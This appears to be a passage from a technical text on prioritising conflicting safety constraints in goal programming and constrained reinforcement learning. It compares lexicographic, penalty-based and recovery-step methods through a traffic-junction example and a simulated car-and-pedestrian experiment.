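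González-Pachón and Romero attribute redundancy to naive ranking and advise against long lists of priorities. Designers can put several goals on one level and weight them, or choose less extreme targets. For safety constraints, though, the designer may have intended a goal to be redundant. If collisions matter more than any amount of blocking, B should have no influence once it conflicts with A. But the fire brigade may see its limit in the list and wrongly assume that it has some effect. Removing each goal in turn and solving again would show which goals affect the solution.

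Ranking goals also implies that no gain on a lower goal can justify any loss on a higher one, a preference few people hold without exception. Suppose redesigning a junction would eliminate blocking but raise the collision rate from 0.3 to 0.3001. A program that ranks the collision goal (A) first would rule out the redesign. Some critics objected to the preemptive form because no continuous utility function can represent such a preference. González-Pachón and Romero reply that the designer should ask whether the people concerned would ever accept a trade. If they would, a weighted form suits them better.

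### Choosing the targets, weights and ranking

A goal program makes explicit which requirements are hard, which deviations count and how it combines them. Multiplier caps and learning rates also determine a compromise, but only implicitly. The method doesn't determine the targets, the weights or the ranking, so the user still has to decide, for example, whether the collision target should be 0.3 or whether A should outrank B.

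González-Pachón and Romero recommend some aids for choosing weights. The people responsible can compare the goals two at a time, and software can convert their answers into weights. They can also look at a proposed solution, revise their preferences and solve again. A sensitivity analysis then shows how far the weights could change without affecting the result. At the junction, where the weights are 2 and 1, $x$ stays at 0.3 as long as A's weight stays above 1. The city therefore needs to agree only on which goal matters more per unit of violation, not on how much more.

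Targets deserve the same scrutiny, particularly if different people set them. Charnes and Cooper observe that each goal may belong to a different player in a game. The Chebyshev form gives the players at the junction a reason to exaggerate. If the road-safety office reports its true limit of 0.3, the vehicle crosses fast 40% of the time. If the office claims to need 0.1, the rate falls to 30%, which is what it wanted. The fire brigade can respond by claiming to tolerate a blocking rate of only 0.3 instead of 0.5, which raises the fast-crossing rate back to 40%. A preemptive program gives the top-ranked office no such reason to exaggerate, because the program already meets that office's true limit in full.

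## Training with constraints in order of priority

A preemptive goal program solves each priority level exactly before it starts the next. Reinforcement learning can't do this, because training only approximates the best value at each level and its measurements are noisy. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the nearest equivalent, in which an engineer trains with the most important constraint alone, then adds the next one, and continues until the constraints conflict. With ten constraints, this takes up to ten full training runs, or about four with a binary search. The engineer also needs a reliable way to tell that a problem is infeasible, which a failed training run does not provide. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to impose the ranking within a single run.

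### Two penalties with a vanishing ratio

In their paper on imitation learning, Andrews and colleagues prioritize constraints by adding a second penalty parameter to the augmented Lagrangian method. They divide the constraints into an upper group, which matters more, and a lower group. The upper constraints use the penalty $\rho_U$ and the lower ones use $\rho_L$, both in the policy's subproblem and in the multiplier update. Each iteration is otherwise unchanged. The ratio $\rho_L/\rho_U$ tends to zero over the run.

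With one penalty level, the method converges to the policy with the smallest sum of squared violations. With two, it tracks the policy that minimises a weighted sum,

$$\rho_U\,\|v_U(\pi)\|^2+\rho_L\,\|v_L(\pi)\|^2,$$

where $v_U$ and $v_L$ are the vectors of upper and lower violations. Suppose some policy meets every upper constraint, and let $r$ be the smallest lower violation among such policies. That policy's weighted sum is $\rho_L r^2$, and the minimiser can't do worse, so

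$$\rho_U\,\|v_U\|^2+\rho_L\,\|v_L\|^2\;\le\;\rho_L\,r^2.$$

Dividing by $\rho_U$ bounds $\|v_U\|^2$ by $r^2$ times the ratio, so the upper violation goes to zero as the ratio does. Dividing by $\rho_L$ shows that the lower violation never exceeds $r$.

For convex problems, Andrews and colleagues prove that the policies converge to the solutions of a three-level problem:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\arg\min_{\pi'}\big\{\|v_L(\pi')\|\;:\;v_U(\pi')=0\big\}.$$

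The solution satisfies the upper group of constraints exactly, then violates the lower group as little as possible, and only then maximises reward. If all the constraints are compatible, this is the original problem. The theorem requires the upper group to be feasible by itself, in addition to the earlier conditions on recession directions and on errors in the subproblems.

The junction example shows how quickly the ranking takes effect. The collision limit A is the upper constraint, with a fixed penalty of 15. The blocking limit B is the lower one, with penalties of 5, 5/2, 5/3 and so on. Andrews and colleagues use the same penalties in their experiment. Both multipliers start at zero.

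| Iteration | Penalty on B | $x$ | Violation of A | New $\lambda_A$ | New $\lambda_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.329 | 0.029 | 1.93 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.320 | 0.020 | 2.23 | 1.23 |
| 15 | 0.33 | 0.304 | 0.004 | 3.64 | 2.64 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.301 | 0.001 | 5.50 | 4.50 |

The multipliers still diverge, as they must when the limits conflict, but they now grow only logarithmically with the number of iterations. With a penalty of 15 on both constraints, $\lambda_A$ would reach 150.5 after 100 iterations.

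The lower penalty must not shrink too fast. Penalties of 5, 5/2, 5/3 and so on add up to infinity, as the theorem requires. If the penalty halved at each iteration, the sum would be only 10, and B's multiplier might stop growing before it was large enough to enforce even a feasible limit. The same problem occurs when a multiplier's learning rate decays too early.

A vanishing ratio also removes the influence of units on the compromise between the two groups, since the ratio still tends to zero when multiplied by a constant. But the units can affect the result for many iterations. If the fire brigade records blocking in units ten times finer, B's penalty becomes a hundred times larger. After 15 iterations, $x$ is then about 0.438, further from the collision limit than the unranked compromise of 0.4, and the method needs more than 600 iterations to bring A's violation below 0.01. Within each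 group, the compromise is still a least-squares one and depends on the units.

### A toy car and a pedestrian

Andrews and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car driving around a closed track, where a pedestrian could suddenly appear on a crosswalk. A network learned to drive by copying 1,000 recorded drives of an expert controller whose steering and acceleration had random errors. When a pedestrian appeared, the expert braked at a constant rate, drawn at random between 2 and 3 in the simulation's units. The limit on total acceleration was 2.5, so some of the recorded emergency stops exceeded it.

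The higher-priority constraint required the car to brake hard enough to stop before reaching a visible pedestrian, and the lower-priority one was the acceleration limit. Training took 15 outer iterations of 5,000 gradient steps each. Andrews and colleagues then measured collisions over 2,000 simulated drives.

| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Network with the pedestrian constraint ranked first | 0% |
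| Network with the acceleration limit alone | 31% |
| Network with both constraints at the same level | 14% |

With only the acceleration limit, the network could no longer brake hard enough, which made it more dangerous than the expert it copied. With both constraints at the same priority, the network violated each less than the expert did but satisfied neither fully. This compromise does little to protect pedestrians, because the car may still not brake hard enough to avoid hitting them.

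The result is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it closely. The theorem assumes a convex problem, but the training problem isn't convex in the network's weights. After 15 iterations, the penalty on the lower-priority constraint was still 1/45 of the penalty on the higher-priority one, so a fixed ratio of 1 to 45 might have prevented collisions just as well. The comparison also lacks a network trained with the pedestrian constraint alone, so one can't tell whether ranking the acceleration limit second achieved more than dropping it.

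Each method has only one collision rate, with no measure of how much the rate varies between training runs. Zero collisions in 2,000 drives is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15% for that network, but another network trained in the same way could do worse. The constraints also apply only at recorded moments, and a learned driver may reach situations that the recordings don't contain. The experiment also caps the braking that the pedestrian constraint can require. This helps keep the upper group feasible, but a car that meets the capped constraint may still be unable to stop for a pedestrian who appears very late.

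### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

A separate line of research builds the ranking into the definition of the best policy. Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári proposed one of the earliest algorithms of this kind in 1998. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a general definition. Start with the set $\Pi_0$ of all policies and, for each objective $J_i$ in order of importance, keep only those within a tolerance $\epsilon_i$ of the best:

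$$\Pi_i=\Big\{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}\;:\;\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_{i-1}}J_i(\pi')-J_i(\pi)\le\epsilon_i\Big\}.$$

If the tolerances are zero, a lower objective matters only when several policies tie exactly for the best value of every higher objective. Such ties are rare when the objectives are continuous. In the junction example, making it the top objective to minimise collisions leaves only $x=0$, as did a top-ranked goal of zero collisions.

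Engineers can leave room for lower priorities by setting a tolerance or a threshold. A tolerance, or slack, limits how far a result may fall short of the best achievable value, while a threshold is an absolute level beyond which further improvement doesn't count. At the junction, a tolerance of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.3 both allow any $x$ up to 0.3, because the lowest possible collision rate is zero. If worn brakes raised that minimum to 0.1, the tolerance would allow a rate of 0.4, while the threshold would still allow only 0.3.

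A method that learns from data needs some tolerance even when the ranking of objectives is strict. When two actions are equally good, their estimated values almost always differ slightly, and without a tolerance the choice between them would depend on noise. Skalse and colleagues prove that their action-value method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the tolerance is positive but smaller than every difference in value between two actions. Read literally, this condition rules out exact ties, so the top objective alone would determine every action. It presumably refers to the smallest nonzero difference. They acknowledge that the condition is strong and that one generally can't know the bound beforehand.

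They also guarantee that, for any tolerance $\tau$, the policy in the long run falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ on each of the top two objectives. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the shortfall on each can be as large as 1. The guarantee doesn't cover lower-priority objectives.

This tolerance applies to single actions, so it can't express a limit on an average. At the junction, crossing slowly scores 1 better than crossing fast on the collision objective. If the tolerance is below 1, the vehicle always crosses slowly. If it is 1 or more, both actions pass, and a strict comparison on blocking then makes the vehicle always cross fast. Therefore, no value of the collision tolerance gives $x=0.3$.

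A second method by Skalse and colleagues uses Lagrange multipliers. It improves the top objective until that objective converges, records the value reached, and then improves the next objective while keeping the top one within a small tolerance of that value. All levels learn in the same run, but the learning rate for each level eventually becomes negligible compared with the rate for the level above. Because every limit is a value that the policy has already reached, the limits can all be satisfied together, but the designer can no longer set fixed limits. At the junction, this method would first drive collisions to zero and then leave almost no room to improve the other objectives.

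### When the top objective is too hard to learn

Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms on three tasks with a safety cost ranked above reward, training each one ten times per task. On a grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction at one step in ten, their action-value method was the safest but earned no reward. This is probably because random movement made every route to the goal slightly risky, so an agent that put safety first stayed away. Their two multiplier-based versions earned the most reward on this task and were about as safe as several competitors.

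In a task with a car at a busy intersection, none of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions. They all collided about as often as a driver acting at random, but they reached the destination more often as training went on. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because training improves the lower-priority objective when the higher-priority one is too difficult. That description is generous when the higher priority is a safety constraint, because the car remained as dangerous as a random driver. Anyone who looked only at the reward would have seen steady progress and missed the collisions.

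Thresholds also cause problems. The 1998 algorithm caps each action's value at the threshold and treats all actions that reach it as equally acceptable. Tercan and Prabhu show how this can fail in a maze where the agent should reach a goal and, as a lower priority, avoid bad tiles. Suppose the goal is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the threshold is 1. Only the final step into the goal reaches the threshold, since the step before it is worth 0.9 and earlier ones less. Until that final step, the agent therefore considers only the goal and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal within reach is worth 1, including walking in circles, so the agent may never reach the goal.

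Tercan and Prabhu also cite an earlier finding by Peter Vamplew and others that the method fails when the constrained quantity accumulates over time, because action values count only future amounts. Safety constraints usually limit quantities of this kind. For example, if a vehicle is allowed three collisions a year and has already had two, the method would still allow three more.

Their alternative works directly on gradients. At each update, the algorithm finds the most important objective that is still below its threshold and computes the direction that improves it. It then adjusts this direction so that it also improves, or at least doesn't worsen, every more important objective. If no such direction exists, it stops. A safety angle sets how closely the direction must align with improving the more important objectives, because a finite step in a neutral direction can still make a curved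 objective worse.

At the junction with A ranked first, a vehicle that starts at $x=0.8$ slows down until it meets the collision limit at 0.3. B is then the first unmet constraint, but any step that helps B raises the collision rate, so training stops at the ranked solution. A vehicle that starts at $x=0.1$ never speeds up, because the basic algorithm protects A's current value, not just its limit. The lane stays blocked 90% of the time, although the collision rate is below its limit. Tercan and Prabhu offer an option that protects a higher objective only when it has no slack, which allows the vehicle to reach 0.3.

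In Tercan and Prabhu's maze experiments, 7 of 10 training runs succeeded on one task and 4 of 10 on the other, where success meant a policy that worked in 90% of test episodes. The thresholded method fails on these tasks, so the results are an improvement, but training is still unreliable, with most runs failing on the second task. Tercan and Prabhu suggest that less noisy gradient estimates would help.

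### Methods that rank constraints only above reward

Several widely used algorithms put safety before reward but do not rank the safety constraints. When these constraints conflict, some other feature of the algorithm determines which takes precedence.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm that at each update considers only policies close to the current one, a set called the trust region. Among those that appear to meet every limit, it selects the one with the highest estimated reward. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this problem has a solution only if the trust region overlaps the feasible region, where every limit is met. Otherwise, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and only reduces the constraint violation.

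Achiam and colleagues give the recovery step for only one constraint. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) modifies the step to sacrifice less reward, but also handles only one constraint. If two constraints can never be satisfied together, every update needs a recovery step, and the engineer has to supply a rule for choosing which cost to lower.

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) deals with several constraints explicitly. Its algorithm improves the reward only when every estimated cost is within a tolerance $\eta$ of its limit. Otherwise it picks any violated constraint and takes one step to reduce that cost. The algorithm has no multipliers that could build up, so the updates don't grow during a conflict.

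At the junction, a tolerance of at least 0.1 makes the limits compatible. With a smaller one, some constraint is always violated and the reward never affects training. To see what happens instead, suppose the tolerance is zero, the run starts at $x=0.52$ and each update changes $x$ by 0.05. The rule for picking the constraint then determines the policy:

| Which violated constraint the update reduces | $x$ in the long run | Average $x$ |
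|---|---|---|
| A if it is violated, otherwise B | 0.27 to 0.32 | 0.295 |
| B if it is violated, otherwise A | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.495 |
| The one with the larger violation | 0.37 to 0.42 | 0.395 |
| A random one | 0.27 to 0.52 | 0.395 |

A program that loops through the constraints and stops at the first violated one follows the rule in one of the top two rows, so the order in which someone typed the constraints becomes their order of priority. The same happens if a programmer extends CPO's recovery step with such a loop.

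CRPO does have a built-in way to detect conflicting limits. It outputs a policy drawn at random from those that met every limit within the tolerance during training. If the conflict exceeds the tolerance and the estimates are accurate, no policy qualifies and the algorithm has nothing to return. A program that saves the latest policy anyway would hide this failure.

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) smooths CRPO's abrupt switching by removing the parts of the reward and cost gradients that oppose each other. The method addresses conflict between reward and safety, not between two safety constraints.

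When several limits are violated, *LOCU* looks for an update direction that reduces all the violations at once without breaking the limits already met. The paper assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists, so its experiments cover narrow feasible regions and unsafe starting points but not constraints that can never all be satisfied. In tasks where a simulated vehicle had to follow a circle, the method met every limit even when the feasible region was narrow, but lost about 21% of the reward.

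A permanent conflict would stop its recovery step. Between speeds of 0.3 and 0.5 at the junction, no change in speed reduces both violations, so the vehicle's speed stays the same. If it starts above 0.5, it slows only to 0.5, because going any slower would break the blocking limit. If it starts below 0.3, it speeds up only to 0.3, because going any faster would break the collision limit. The untrained policy's initial speed would therefore determine which limits the vehicle breaks.

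Sun and colleagues avoid a recovery step by penalizing the sum of all violations with a single weight. They prove that, with a large enough weight, the total violation never increases from one update to the next. At the junction, the vehicle settles at $x=0.5$ with the whole violation on the collision limit, the same result as with equal linear penalty weights on slack.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) ranks its recovery steps. It limits both the average cost and a bound on unusually high costs. If no nearby policy meets the average limit, the update reduces the average cost. Otherwise, it brings the bound on high costs back within its limit if necessary, and it pursues reward only when a nearby policy can meet both limits. This ranking requires no judgement about whose safety matters more, because the average limit must be met before the other can be. Two costs that harm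 different people have no such natural order.

### Arguments for and against strict priority

The main advantage of a priority order is that people decide before training which constraint to sacrifice. A road-safety office and a fire brigade can dispute whether collisions matter more than blocked ambulances without knowing anything about multipliers. The priorities also still apply when other numbers change. If the reward for crossing fast rises from 1 to 100, the ranked solution at the junction is still $x=0.3$, whereas linear penalty weights of 10 would let the vehicle always cross fast. Skalse and colleagues add that ranking suits a designer who wants a system to be as safe as possible but doesn't know what level of safety is attainable.

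Without a set order of priority, constraints are often ranked by accident. CRPO, CPO's recovery step and *LOCU* all favour one limit or split the violation between limits, for reasons such as the order in which the limits are listed or the starting policy.

As in preemptive goal programming, however, a tiny gain on a higher constraint can justify a large loss on a lower one. Thresholds prevent this only while the higher limit is attainable. Suppose worn brakes put the collision limit of 0.3 out of reach, and the vehicle has two ways to approach the junction:

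| Approach | Collision rate | Blocking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Creeping forward | 0.310 | 0.90 |
| Driving slowly | 0.311 | 0.20 |

The priority order selects creeping forward. To prevent one collision in a thousand crossings, the vehicle blocks ambulances at 700 more of them. A tolerance of 0.001 at the top level would allow the better approach, but whoever chooses that tolerance decides how many extra collisions are acceptable for the sake of the ambulances. Tolerances therefore bring back some of the numerical judgement that a strict ranking avoids.

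Ranking also doesn't settle conflicts within the upper group. If that group is infeasible on its own, Andrews and colleagues note in their proof that the hierarchical method would first find the group's closest feasible problem. Each office therefore has an incentive to insist that its own limit belongs in the upper group. If both succeed, the vehicle crosses fast 40% of the time, as it did with no ranking, and the units of measurement again determine how the violation is divided between the two limits. The constraints in the lower group can then affect only the choices that this compromise leaves open, and at the junction it leaves none.
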